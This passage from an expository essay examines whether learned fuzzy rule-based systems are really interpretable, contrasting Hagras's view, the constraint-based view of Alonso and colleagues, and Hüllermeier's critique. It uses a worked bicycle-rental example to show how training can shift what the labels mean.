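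For a bell curve, the program finds the position by comparing the centre of the curve with the average of the data. Each half standard deviation from the average moves the word one step from "medium". If the average temperature at the bicycle stand were 18 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C, a set centred on 24 °C would lie two steps above "medium", and the rule would begin "IF temperature is huge". A person would have written "warm", but the program chooses the word only from the distribution of the values, without any information about how people talk about the weather.

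Simiński and Wnuk illustrate the conversion with four rules they wrote by hand to describe a surface with two hills and two hollows. In the English version, the output is "strictly giant" when both inputs are "loosely tiny" or both are "loosely large", and "strictly micro" when one input is tiny and the other large. The phrases are odd, but a reader can still see that the output is high where the inputs match and low where they differ.

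A less visible weakness is that the words for sharpness can depend on the data's units. For bell curves, the program chooses the word by comparing the standard deviation with fixed limits. A value from 2 up to 5 gives "mildly", and 5 or more gives "loosely". A standard deviation of 4 °C is 7.2 °F, so unless someone first puts the data on a common scale, the same fuzzy set is "mildly" large in Celsius and "loosely" large in Fahrenheit.

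## The case that linguistic rules make a model understandable

Some defenders of fuzzy rules argue that the format alone makes a model understandable, because the model consists of IF-THEN sentences in everyday words. Others argue that for the model to be understandable, the designer must also limit the number of rules and keep the words close to their ordinary meaning.

### People already reason in vague words

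Hagras, in *Towards Human Understandable Explainable AI*, sets out the strong view, using driving as an example. A driver thinks that if the car ahead is close and the road is slightly slippery, it is time to slow down, rather than "if the car ahead is less than 2.5 m away and the road is 10% slippery, reduce speed by 25%". Drivers would struggle to put a number on "close", and their numbers would differ, yet they talk to one another in such words without trouble. Hagras concludes that lay users can easily read and analyse a model whose rules use the same kind of words. Bouchon-Meunier, Laurent and Lesot (2022), in *XAI*, similarly argue that fuzzy logic is closer than many other frameworks to human cognition, reasoning and intuitions.

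Hagras also argues that sharp categories are unnatural. If a bank counts an income as high from $100,000 upwards, $100,001 is high and $99,999 is low, although nobody would describe two such similar salaries that way. Fuzzy sets make the change gradual. In Hagras's example, all experts agree that an income below $80,000 is low and that one above $180,000 is not, and between those amounts the degree to which an income is low decreases. If it decreases linearly, $150,000 is low to degree 0.3, and a difference of two dollars changes the degree by 0.00002.

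The bank still has to accept or refuse the loan, though. If high income counts for acceptance and low income for refusal, the decision changes abruptly at $130,000, where both membership degrees are 0.5, even though "high" and "low" no longer have sharp boundaries.

Hagras suggests reading the degrees as poll results, so that if $150,000 is high to degree 0.7, seven people out of ten would call it high. A researcher can then check a curve by asking people, whereas Zadeh left the curve to the judgement of whoever draws it. A learned curve may well fail this check, because training adjusts curves to reduce prediction error, not to match how people talk.

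People also disagree about what words mean, so experts at three banks might draw three different curves for "low income". To handle this, Hagras recommends type-2 fuzzy sets, in which the degree is a range, so $150,000 might be low to a degree of 0.3 to 0.5. Hagras calls it a misconception that lay people find these sets difficult, because they can picture them as a core that all experts accept, surrounded by a grey zone. That picture is simple, but working out a prediction means carrying a range through every step of the calculation.

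### Experts can check and correct the rules

In *Obtaining interpretable fuzzy classification rules from medical data*, Nauck and Kruse (1999) say that users of a medical classifier should be able to understand it and evaluate its results. They consider fuzzy classifiers especially suitable because their rules are simple, linguistically interpretable, and free of some drawbacks of rules with sharp boundaries.

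Under the bicycle stand's holiday rule, warm, calm days bring low demand. The owner would see at a glance that this is wrong and could correct it by changing one word. In an ordinary neural network, the same mistake would be spread over many weights, and the owner might notice it only after a run of bad predictions.

Hagras makes a similar point with a rule for bank loans: IF income is high AND the applicant owns a home AND time at the address is high THEN the applicant is a good customer. Hagras thinks any user or analyst can read this rule, and stresses that lenders can add their own rules for situations missing from the historical data. For example, a bank whose records cover only years of growth could write a rule for a recession.

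This is probably the best argument for the strong view, because spotting a bad rule takes much less work than computing a prediction. The owner of the stand needs to know only the bicycle trade and the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the owner has to assume that the words keep that meaning in the model. If training had moved "warm" to 5 °C, the rule that warm, calm days bring low demand might be correct, and changing it would make the predictions worse.

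Hagras also compares fuzzy rules with anchors, a method that explains a single prediction by one sharp rule that almost guarantees it, whatever else is true of the case. If a model predicts that someone earns less than $50,000, the anchor might be that the person has no education beyond high school. Hagras objects that people usually weigh points for and against rather than decide by a single rule. Several fuzzy rules firing at once come closer to this. When the bicycle classifier gave "busy" 0.6, "ordinary" 0.4 and "quiet" 0.25, a reader could see which label scored highest and how close the others came.

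The strong view has spread well beyond specialists in fuzzy logic. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) says fuzzy rules make models more understandable because they operate in linguistic terms. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls both the fuzzy sets and the rules self-explanatory. Designers still build on the idea. In *Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Prediction for Trustworthy Decision-Making in Maritime* (2026), a neural network makes the prediction. A small fuzzy decision tree is fitted to the network's outputs on similar cases and provides rules with words such as "low", "medium" and "high". The paper describes these rules as human-readable, and they may well be, but they only approximate the network's behavior around one case.

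Even these sources acknowledge exceptions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* warns that many rules, or many conditions in one rule, make a model harder to interpret. Hagras concedes that a fuzzy system with many inputs can have so many rules that it becomes a black box, and recommends evolutionary search methods that keep each rule to three to six conditions, even with thousands of inputs. The biomedical framework adds that some interpretability may be lost when data is transformed, for example by taking the logarithm of a measurement. Apart from this last point, the exceptions concern the number or length of rules, and none covers a short rule base whose words mislead.

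### Necessary but not sufficient

Alonso, Castiello and Mencar, in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems*, call fuzzy logic "a necessary yet not a sufficient requirement" for modelling perceptions in words. By their account, until about 1990 designers mostly wrote a few simple Mamdani rules by hand, and hardly anyone published on interpretability because everyone took it for granted. In the 1990s, researchers began to learn rules from data and pursued accuracy, which led to extremely complicated rules. Some of them then began to say that being fuzzy does not by itself make a model interpretable. The mapping from words to fuzzy sets is in principle arbitrary, as Alonso and colleagues point out, so a designer can attach a misleading word to a curve.

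Some researchers argue that people can understand fuzzy systems if designers build them with care. In *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index*, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez (2009) call fuzzy systems that meet certain constraints "gray boxes", because a person can check and understand every element. They contrast these with black boxes, in which mathematical formulas link inputs to outputs. The survey *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) makes the same claim, and says that whether it holds depends heavily on the design.

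The bicycle model is a gray box in this sense. Anyone can inspect each of its four rules and seven curves in a few minutes. But its last step is a mathematical formula, the centroid, and a person can inspect every part without knowing what the parts produce together.

Alonso and colleagues list the constraints by level, from single fuzzy sets to the whole rule base. These are some of the main ones, with examples of how a version of the bicycle model could break them:

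| Level | Constraint | A violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy set | At least one value belongs to the set fully | "Warm" peaks at 0.8, so no day is simply warm |
| Fuzzy set | A value between two others belongs at least as much as the weaker of them | 18 °C and 24 °C are warm, but 21 °C is not |
| Partition | There are few enough sets to remember, usually three to five | Temperature has twelve sets |
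| Partition | Every value belongs to some set to a minimum degree | 12 °C is warm to degree 0.2 and belongs to no other set |
| Partition | The sets keep the order of their words | "Hot" peaks at a lower temperature than "warm" |
| Rule | The condition is short | One rule also mentions rain, humidity, weekday and season |
| Rule base | On every input, some rule fires above a threshold, usually 0.5 | On some days no rule fires above 0.3 |
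| Rule base | Few rules fire at once, and each dominates in its own region | On most days four rules fire about equally |

Alonso and colleagues want as few rules as possible to contribute to a decision, so that users can tell what each rule contributed. This conflicts with Hagras's argument about weighing points for and against, since Hagras considers it natural for several rules to contribute.

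Some constraints also conflict. Clearly distinct fuzzy sets tend to leave gaps between them, which can only be closed by making the sets overlap. The usual compromise is to let neighbouring sets cross at a membership degree of 0.5, as warm and hot do at 25 °C. Other constraints depend on arithmetic that does not appear in the rules. At 24 °C and 5 km/h, the strongest bicycle rule passes the threshold of 0.5 if AND takes the minimum of the membership degrees, but not if it multiplies them.

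Alonso and colleagues also advise designers to defuzzify only when strictly necessary. In the bicycle model, for example, the combined shape stretched from 0 to 100 hires before the centroid reduced it to 56.8. A user who sees only "56.8 hires" might think the prediction is far more precise than the rules behind it.

Designers can build some of the constraints into the learning method. *HILK++*, a method for building fuzzy classifiers, first uses ordinary decision trees to select the inputs. It then generates several strong partitions for each input and keeps the one that best fits the data's distribution.

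### Complexity and meaning

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, proposed a two-by-two classification of these constraints. It groups them by whether they concern the model's complexity or its meaning, and by whether they apply to the rule base or the fuzzy partitions.

| | Rule base | Fuzzy partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules, number of conditions | Number of membership functions, number of variables |
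| Meaning | Consistency of the rules, number of rules firing at once, transparency of the rule structure, cointension | Coverage, full membership for some value, distinguishability, degrees that add up to about 1, closeness to curves that a user has accepted |

The top row requires only counting. The bicycle model has four rules with eight conditions between them, and seven membership functions for two inputs and one output. The bottom row requires more judgement. For instance, two rules are inconsistent if their conditions are similar but their conclusions are not, so someone has to decide what counts as similar.

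Gacto and colleagues found that most published work uses measures from the top row, and that the bottom row has no widely accepted measures. Some researchers have used the classification as a checklist. *A new algorithm for identity verification* (2016), a paper on handwritten signatures, lists the four boxes and says that its rules meet all of them. But the classification sorts measures without setting a required score for any of them, so it is unclear what it means to meet a box.

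The two rows correspond roughly to readability and comprehensibility, terms often used in the field. *FRULER* (2015), which presents a method for learning fuzzy rules that predict numbers, defines readability as the simplicity of the system's structure, and treats comprehensibility as dependent on what the system's parts mean and how it draws conclusions. Alonso and colleagues link readability to the limits of short-term memory and comprehensibility to how the reader interprets the words.

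Comprehensibility in this sense is a property of the model, whereas comprehension is something a person shows in a test. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), a paper on rule-based models in general, connects the two by defining one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Under that definition, researchers have to test people to establish how comprehensible a model is.

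### Cointension: whether the words fit the curves

On the conditional view, the words in a fuzzy rule should meet a standard called cointension. The rule's curves and operators fix its explicit meaning, which determines the output. Its implicit meaning is what a reader takes from the words. Alonso and Mencar, in *Building Cognitive Cities with Explainable Artificial Intelligent Systems*, consider a model interpretable if the two meanings match closely. They start from Michalski's 1983 postulate that what a computer learns from data should resemble, in structure and meaning, what a human expert might write after observing the same things.

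The term "cointension" comes from Zadeh, who used it for the closeness between a model and the thing it models. Gacto and colleagues keep this definition, although it is closer to accuracy than to clarity. Depending on the paper, a "cointensive" model may therefore be one that predicts well or one whose words mean what they seem to mean, which is the sense that matters for users.

Alonso and Mencar give an example from a system that advises European households on saving energy. One rule reads: IF average cluster consumption is high AND hourly household consumption is high THEN the household's consumption is similar to that of other households in the same cluster. The rule seems understandable, as far as one can judge without asking the residents, because its conclusion is what anyone would expect when a household and its group both use a lot of energy. The designers also took the rule's terms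 from the vocabulary of the field and represented them with strong fuzzy partitions.

Simiński and Wnuk's software might produce a rule that begins "IF temperature is huge" for a set centred on 24 °C. This would mislead readers, who would expect the rule to apply in a heatwave.

Judging rules one by one is slow and subjective. *A Logic-Based Approach for Evaluating Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule-Based Classifiers* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2009) automated part of the work by assuming that readers expect IF-THEN sentences to obey ordinary logic. The program treats the rules as rows of a truth table, simplifies the table, and turns the result back into fuzzy rules. If the simplified rules classify about as accurately as the original ones, the classifier passes the test. If accuracy differs significantly, a reader who reasons logically from the rules would be misled.

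Suppose the bicycle stand sorts days into busy and quiet with three rules:

- IF temperature is warm AND wind is calm THEN the day is busy.
- IF temperature is warm AND wind is windy THEN the day is busy.
- IF temperature is hot THEN the day is quiet.

If every day is either calm or windy, logic reduces the first two rules to "IF temperature is warm THEN the day is busy". A 23 °C day is warm to degree 0.7 and hot to degree 0.3. With the original curves, a wind of 8 km/h is calm to degree 0.6 and windy to degree 0.4. The original rules then give "busy" 0.6 and "quiet" 0.3, and the simplified ones give "busy" 0.7 and "quiet" 0.3, so both classify the day as busy. The two versions classify every day between 20 and 30 °C the same way, because the wind always belongs to one of its two sets to a degree of at least 0.5.

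Suppose training narrows the wind sets, so that "calm" reaches 0 at 10 km/h and "windy" starts at 6 km/h and reaches 1 at 16. A wind of 8 km/h is then both calm and windy to degree 0.2. The original rules give "busy" 0.2, so they predict "quiet", which has 0.3, while the simplified rules give "busy" 0.7. A reader who learns that warm days are busy in either kind of wind would confidently but wrongly predict a busy day. Both words still fit their curves fairly well, and the rule base is as short as before.

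Some learned classifiers do have this kind of problem. *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases* (Mencar, Castiello and Fanelli, 2011) applied the approach to existing classifiers that different learning methods had produced from a well-known dataset. Some failed even though they had the right format and a structure simple enough to count as interpretable, which is the clearest evidence for the conditional view over the strong one. *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), by the same researchers, showed that it is possible to build classifiers that pass, remain accurate and are simple enough to read.

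However, the test involves no readers. Mencar and colleagues used logical laws in place of a user's own knowledge because that knowledge is difficult to write down. A pass shows that the rules combine as a logical reader would expect, but the labels could still be wrong. If someone swapped "warm" and "hot" throughout the three bicycle rules and left the curves in place, the result would be the same.

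### What each view predicts about users

If the format itself makes a model understandable, lay readers of a short fuzzy rule base should make fewer mistakes about its outputs than readers of an equally short and accurate model in another form, such as a decision tree with sharp thresholds. The advantage should be greatest near the boundaries, where Hagras finds thresholds least natural. Experts should notice a deliberately falsified rule and, after correcting it, foresee how the predictions will change. If people liked reading the rules but did no better on such questions, that would count against the strong view.

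If the conditional view is right, readers should understand some fuzzy models' predictions better than others'. Suppose two groups read the four original bicycle rules, but "warm" peaks at 20 °C in one group's model and at 32 °C in the other's. Because the text is identical, both groups should find it equally readable and report understanding it equally well, but the second group should make more mistakes about what the model predicts. A classifier that fails the logical test should also mislead its readers more often than one that passes. If readers did equally well with both, the constraints on meaning would make no practical difference to them.

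Supporters of the conditional view differ on who should benefit. *Paving the way from Fuzzy Logic towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a talk announcement from CiTIUS, the Spanish research centre where Alonso worked, says that users can easily understand interpretable fuzzy models "no matter their background". But after a web poll in which answers varied widely, Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez concluded that understanding depends strongly on a person's experience, preferences and knowledge. Testing both specialists and lay people could settle this.

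Alonso and colleagues also expect interpretable fuzzy models to convince users of their reliability, and call this the most important reason for adopting them. They may be right, but users could trust a model more without understanding it better.

The conditional view is hard to disprove, because its supporters can usually attribute a bad result to some constraint that the tested model broke. Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not accept all the constraints and that their validity may depend on the application. Alonso and Mencar add that most findings on the interpretability of fuzzy systems rest on common-sense arguments and heuristics. A fair test would require researchers to specify the constraints a model must meet before measuring how well people understand it.

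## The case that learned fuzzy rules are no easier to understand than other models

In *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems*, the computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier (2017) doubts that a fuzzy model learned from data can be understandable. Under the heading "The myth of interpretability", Hüllermeier argues that current learning methods produce fuzzy models that are no more interpretable than other models, and often less so. Supporters of the strong view and of the conditional view agree that a learned fuzzy model can be understandable.

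The argument leaves one kind of fuzzy model alone. Hüllermeier accepts that fuzzy rules are understandable when an expert has written them.

### Rules that an expert wrote

Hüllermeier's example comes from the textile industry. When a factory dyes polyester at high temperature, the colour yield (roughly, the depth of the colour) depends on the temperature, the dyeing time and the concentration of the dye. An expert described this relationship in eight rules:

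| Rule | Temperature | Time | Concentration | Colour yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | very low |
| 2 | medium | – | high | high |
| 3 | high | – | low | medium |
| 4 | low | high | low | very low |
| 5 | high | – | high | very high |
| 6 | medium | low | high | medium |
| 7 | medium | high | high | high |
| 8 | low | low | high | low |

A dash means the rule omits that input, so rule 2 is "IF temperature is medium AND concentration is high THEN colour yield is high".

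Someone still has to add the curves and the calculation methods, but Hüllermeier thinks the expert will understand the resulting model because it is close to what the expert had in mind and has only a few inputs.

This may be too generous. A Mamdani system can't treat one rule as an exception to another, but the expert probably meant rule 6 as an exception to rule 2: medium heat and plenty of dye give a high yield, but only a medium one if the dyeing time is short. Rule 2 has the same conditions as rule 6 except the one about time, so it always fires at least as strongly. For a short run at medium heat with plenty of dye, the model therefore predicts something between medium and high. Rule 7 never affects the prediction if the system takes minimums and maximums, because rule 2 has the same conclusion and fires at least as strongly. No rule covers medium heat with little dye.

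The expert could explain the reason for every rule and still mispredict the short run. Hüllermeier acknowledges that a complete and consistent rule base is hard to write, and that it is hard to correct because the rules, curves and operators interact.

### From producer to consumer

If the factory has measurements of past runs, a program can look for rules and curves that reproduce them. Hüllermeier compares this to ordinary statistical regression. The expert, who used to be the "producer" of the model, becomes its "consumer" and has to make sense of rules that the program found.

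In an earlier paper, *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?* (2015), Hüllermeier suggests that fuzzy models gained their reputation for clarity when people wrote the rules by hand. Hüllermeier complains that many researchers now equate "fuzzy" with "linguistic" and "linguistic" with "interpretable".

This explains why experts understand their own rules better than learned ones, but most users never wrote any rules. A machine operator who receives an expert's eight dyeing rules didn't write them either. The operator still has an advantage over someone with a learned model, because the expert probably used words like "high temperature" the way other people in the factory do.

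A compromise is for the expert to write the rules and a program to fit only the curves. Hüllermeier reports that this worked well for colour yield. The expert recognises every rule in the model, which helps as long as the curves stay near where the expert would have drawn them. If they move far, the familiar wording could make the change harder to notice.

### Curves that fit the data rather than the words

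Training tunes fuzzy sets for accuracy rather than meaning. The sets also depend on which rows are in the data, and a few outliers can shift them. Hüllermeier therefore sees no guarantee that anyone can find a meaningful label for each set, or that different users would understand the label in the same way.

Fuzzy sets that follow the distribution of the data have the same problem. In Hüllermeier's example, people's ages do not fall into three clusters that one could call "young", "middle-aged" and "old".

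Some researchers who favour fuzzy explanations share this concern. Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024) warn in *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems* that labels not grounded in meaning may undermine a system's explainability. Alonso, a leading supporter of the conditional view, is a co-author.

Labels can still be misleading when designers constrain the training, as supporters suggest. Constraints like those in NEFCLASS, which keep the fuzzy sets in order and overlapping, would allow "warm" to peak at 5 °C as long as "hot" peaked higher.

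A stricter reply is to leave the curves unadjusted. In the comparison by Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues, adjusting them made little difference to accuracy on nine of ten datasets. However, the unadjusted curves were based on the distribution of the data, so the comparison did not measure how much accuracy a designer would lose by drawing curves to match how people ordinarily use the words.

### What the user gets to see

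Hüllermeier also complains that researchers rarely say how they would present a model to its users. Showing them the membership functions might overload them with technical detail, while describing the rules only in words works only if the labels are good.

Even a sensible label can be hard to understand. A well-known dataset describes iris flowers by the size of their petals and sepals, and a fuzzy rule for it might begin "IF petal length is medium". Hüllermeier points out that only a botanist who knows irises could tell what this means. A condition such as "petal length is between 3.5 and 5.1" is clearer, even if its sharp limits seem unnatural, because anyone can measure a petal in centimetres and check whether it meets the condition.

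A glossary that gives the range of each label would probably solve this better for some labels than for others. Readers know they don't know the range of "medium petal length" and will look it up, but people seldom look up words they think they know, such as "warm". If readers do have to look up every label, they are reading numbers with an extra step, which loses part of the advantage claimed for words. An exact entry would also be longer than Hüllermeier's interval, because a set with a flat top and sloping sides needs four numbers instead of two.

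Sometimes users do not see the rules at all. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) attached Takagi-Sugeno rules to a network that classifies images, and they describe rule-based systems of this kind as highly interpretable. But the rules' conditions refer to unnamed features, as in Hostetter and Chi's image-based rules. For each rule, users instead see a typical training image and a map of the pixels that mattered most for classifying it.

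These maps helped the developers. On photographs of clothing, the maps for shoes showed the faint outline of a top, which led Yeganejou and colleagues to a flaw in how they had prepared the data. Fixing it raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. The typical images were a less reliable guide to the rules. The image for "T-shirt/top" showed a garment with sleeves, but the network correctly classified 31 of the 32 sleeveless tops the researchers picked out. The researchers left the question of whether the maps help users to future studies.

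### Many rules acting together

Hüllermeier grants that a single rule may be understandable. But an accurate model usually needs many rules, and they may interact in ways that are hard to understand as a whole. Rule weights and complicated methods of combining the rules' outputs make the interactions even harder to understand.

Hüllermeier blames the flat structure of rule bases. Each rule covers only a small region of the possible inputs. The number of rules needed therefore grows exponentially, or nearly so, with the number of inputs, as the number of label combinations did for the wine data.

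The usual reply is to keep models small. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) lists the common techniques: pruning, merging and simplifying rules, selecting inputs, and compressing the rule base. How much accuracy a smaller model loses depends on the task. In *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025) trained small fuzzy classifiers and several ordinary rule learners on five datasets. On one with 19,020 rows, six fuzzy rules classified 81% of the test cases correctly, the same as a decision tree with 1,336 rules. On another, which describes vehicles by 18 measurements, the best fuzzy classifier reached 55% with ten rules, while a non-fuzzy learner reached 68% with 16. These fuzzy classifiers learned by evolutionary search instead of neural training, but the results suggest that Hüllermeier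 is right about some problems and too pessimistic about others.

Hüllermeier does not deny that fuzzy logic can help people build interpretable models. In a longer version of the argument, *From knowledge-based to data-driven fuzzy modeling*, Hüllermeier recommends fuzzy pattern trees, which combine fuzzy sets in layers instead of listing rules. For colour yield, such a tree might average the degrees to which temperature and time are high, then take the smaller of that average and the degree to which concentration is high. The result would be the degree to which the yield is high.

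A pattern tree's structure is compact, and each step is simple. But its fuzzy sets still need labels, so Hüllermeier's objection to learned labels also applies to it. Hüllermeier helped develop pattern trees and so has an interest in their success.

### Listing the rules that fired

A user may want to understand only one prediction, not the whole model. A program can then print just the rules that fired. This works well in a classifier where the strongest rule decides.

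Listing the rules that fire works less well as an explanation when the model blends its rules. At 24 °C and 5 km/h, all four bicycle rules fire, so the list is the entire rule base and does not explain why the model predicts 56.8 hires.

Fingrams is a tool that draws maps of rules that fire together. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), it scores a rule base as less comprehensible the more of its rules fire together. The score is based on the assumption that this overlap confuses readers, and does not test whether it does.

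Researchers who doubt that fuzzy rules are self-explanatory often cite Jerry Mendel, who co-invented the method HyFIS uses to make its rules, and Piero Bonissone. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues cite Mendel and Bonissone's 2021 paper, *Critical Thinking About Explainable AI (XAI) for Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, when they call the interpretability of linguistic variables debatable, especially if there are many of them or users don't know the vocabulary. *On the interpretability of fuzzy knowledge base systems* cites both researchers for the point that fuzzy rule systems are not inherently interpretable and need to stay simple.

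The 2024 edition of Mendel's textbook, *Explainable Uncertain Rule-Based Fuzzy Systems*, has new material on how to obtain fuzzy sets that model words. The publisher describes these sets as necessary for explainable AI. A designer who had such a model of "warm" could use the word only for learned curves that resemble it. That would help with labels, but it would not show a reader how four overlapping rules produce 56.8.

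### Decision trees and formulas

Some of these objections apply equally to decision trees. Hüllermeier says that accurate trees often have hundreds of nodes, and that nobody finds trees of that size easy to read. A tree's thresholds also depend on the sample, just as learned fuzzy sets do.

Trees and fuzzy rules can both mislead people about causes. A program trained on the bicycle stand's records might learn that demand is high when ice-cream sales are high, because both rise in good weather. The owner could use this rule to predict the model's output, but would be wrong to think that giving away ice cream would bring in more cyclists. Zhang, Wagner and Garibaldi argue in *Explain the world* that rules should ideally capture causal relationships, so that people can learn from them about the world as well as about the system's behaviour.

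The objection to labels applies mainly to fuzzy rules. A decision tree normally shows its thresholds as numbers, so readers can see where "warm" would begin, unless someone replaces the numbers with words.

Rule overlap is also a problem that trees avoid, because every case follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues illustrate the difference with three fuzzy rules for sorting cases into classes, here called A, B and C:

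- IF the first measurement is low THEN the class is A.
- IF the second measurement is high THEN the class is B.
- IF the first measurement is high THEN the class is C.

A reader can quickly see from the rules where each class is most likely. But if the first measurement is low and the second is high, the reader can't tell from the text whether the case belongs to A or B. The classifier chooses A if the first measurement is low to a greater degree than the second is high. Writing out all such comparisons took six rules that never conflict.

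Larger rule bases can translate into far more rules of this kind. For the vehicle data, eight fuzzy rules became 686, compared with 94 in the decision tree. In another dataset, three fuzzy rules became only four, while the tree had 58. A person who knows that the strongest rule determines the prediction can work from the original eight rules instead of reading all 686, but needs the curves to find out which rule is strongest.

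Hüllermeier also questions the assumption that people understand rules better than formulas. Medical researchers, who care a lot about interpretability, commonly use logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. Hüllermeier says that rule models are almost absent from the field, and that researchers like logistic regression because each weight has a clear meaning, such as how strongly smoking raises the risk of lung cancer. This is a good reason not to assume that rules are easier to understand. But a method's popularity is weak evidence that people understand it, because researchers may also choose it out of habit or because journals expect it.

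### The points of fact in dispute

Despite the phrase "myth of interpretability", Hüllermeier agrees with supporters of the conditional view, such as Alonso and colleagues, that fuzzy sets alone do not make a model interpretable and that designers have to balance interpretability against accuracy. They disagree about whether designers can meet the constraints in practice and still get a useful model.

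Hüllermeier's papers do not settle this, because they are critical essays without tests of readers, and Hüllermeier describes the view in the 2015 one as subjective. But Hüllermeier argues that researchers who call their learned models interpretable also lack evidence, since they would have to present the models and inspect them carefully, which they almost never do. Some compute interpretability scores instead, which Hüllermeier thinks seem more objective than they are. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (2025) has since compared such criteria with the results of a user study, and some mattered less than expected.

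Four questions of fact remain between the two sides:

- Do the labels keep their meaning after training? Hüllermeier expects learned fuzzy sets to match the ordinary meaning of words only by chance. Supporters of constraints think that designers can preserve the meaning.
- Can a model be accurate with few enough rules for a person to take in? Hüllermeier thinks this is rare outside small problems, while the supporters rely on pruning, merging and selecting inputs.
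- Can readers tell what a model will do when several rules fire at once? Hagras thinks people naturally weigh several rules against each other. Hüllermeier thinks the interactions make a rule base hard to understand as a whole.
- Do people who read learned fuzzy rules do better on comprehension tests than people who read an equally accurate tree or formula? The strong view implies that they do, and Hüllermeier's position implies that they do no better and may do worse.

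## Whether the labels keep their meaning after training

Training can change what a word in a fuzzy rule means without changing the rule's text. Suppose the bicycle stand's records include many windless days of about 20 °C with only 60 hires. For a windless day at 20 °C, the original model predicts 83.3 hires, because only the warm-and-calm rule fires. Training can reduce this error by moving the curve for "hot" from (20, 30, 40) to (14, 24, 34). A 20 °C day is then hot to degree 0.6, so the hot-and-calm rule also fires, and its output, "medium", lowers the prediction to 59.6 hires.

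Training leaves the wording of the four printed rules unchanged, but it can change what their labels mean. It only compares the predicted number of hires with the real one, so the model may come to treat 20 °C as fairly hot if that reduces the error. A reader will still take 20 °C to be warm, find the warm-and-calm rule and expect high demand.

In *Constrained neuro fuzzy inference methodology for explainable personalised modelling*, Singh, Doborjeh and colleagues (2023) trained neuro-fuzzy networks to distinguish young people at high risk of psychosis from healthy ones, using gene activity on a scale from 0 to 1. For the gene CHRM5, training without constraints produced three fuzzy sets. One lay entirely inside another, and one had its centre outside the scale, so nobody could sensibly name them "low", "medium" and "high".

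### Measuring set overlap

After the move, "warm" and "hot" cover many of the same temperatures. The Jaccard index, which merging methods also use, measures this set overlap as shared area divided by total area:

J(A, B) = ∫ min(A(x), B(x)) dx / ∫ max(A(x), B(x)) dx

The index is 0 for sets that don't overlap and 1 for identical sets. Each of the two triangles has an area of 10. Before training, they share a triangle from 20 to 30 °C that is 0.5 high and has an area of 2.5. Together they cover 10 + 10 − 2.5 = 17.5, so the index is 2.5 / 17.5 = 0.14. After training moves one triangle toward the other, the shared triangle runs from 14 to 30 °C, is 0.8 high and has an area of 6.4. The index is then 6.4 / 13.6 = 0.47.

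A lower index means greater distinguishability, which is how clearly the sets differ and therefore how well separate words suit them. But the index compares the sets only with each other. If training moved both curves down by 6 °C, to (4, 14, 24) and (14, 24, 34), the index would still be 0.14, although a 14 °C day would now count as fully warm.

### What the constraints require

Distinguishability is one of the constraints that designers commonly place on a variable's fuzzy sets. The table shows how the main constraints apply to "warm" and "hot" between 20 and 30 °C.

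| Constraint | Requirement | Before training | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normality | Each set contains some value to degree 1 | Met, at 20 and 30 °C | Met, at 20 and 24 °C |
| Order | The sets follow the order of their words | Met | Met |
| Coverage | Every value belongs to some set to at least 0.5 | Met | Broken: 30 °C reaches only 0.4 |
| Distinguishability | Set overlap is small | Jaccard index 0.14 | Jaccard index 0.47 |
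| Strong partition | The degrees add up to 1 at every value | Met | Broken: they add up to 1.6 at 24 °C |

In *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005) give a reason for choosing these constraints. Almost anyone would accept that the words "small", "medium" and "large" come in that order, and that everything is either small or at least medium, but not both. The curves should obey the same relations. Bodenhofer and Bauer prove that normal fuzzy sets do so exactly when they are in order, have no dips and form a strong partition. Order alone is not enough, because all three words could still share a single curve.

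The proof uses a version of AND that adds two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. At 24 °C the original curves give 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0, so the day is both warm and hot to degree 0. The moved curves give 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6. A Mamdani system usually takes the smaller degree instead, which is 0.4 even for the original curves. The theorem is therefore a weaker argument for strong partitions when the rules are Mamdani rules.

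The constraints also make training simpler. Three independent trapezoids need twelve numbers, while three that form a strong partition need only four, because each falling edge fixes the next rising edge. Bodenhofer and Bauer doubt that this must lead to a "painful loss of accuracy". But the four numbers can lie anywhere on the scale, so "large" could begin at a value that people consider small.

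Bell curves, which HyFIS uses, cannot form a strong partition. Pota and Esposito, in *Insights into Interpretability of Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, add that the curves can get out of order when their widths differ. Suppose "warm" has its centre at 20 °C and a width of 12, and "hot" has its centre at 30 °C and a width of 5. Under HyFIS's formula, a 40 °C day is warm to degree 0.06 but hot only to degree 0.02.

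Pota and Esposito recommend flat-topped curves with smooth, S-shaped sides. Where one set's curve falls, the next one's rises by the same amount, so a value's degrees of membership always add up to 1. Gradient descent still works with these curves. They tried them on 699 breast-tissue samples, and four rules about two measurements, each either "low" or "high", classified 96.1% of the samples correctly. This shows that a classifier with these curves can be accurate, but they don't report the accuracy of the same classifier with unconstrained curves, so we can't tell how much accuracy the constraint loses, if any.

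### Keeping the curves fixed

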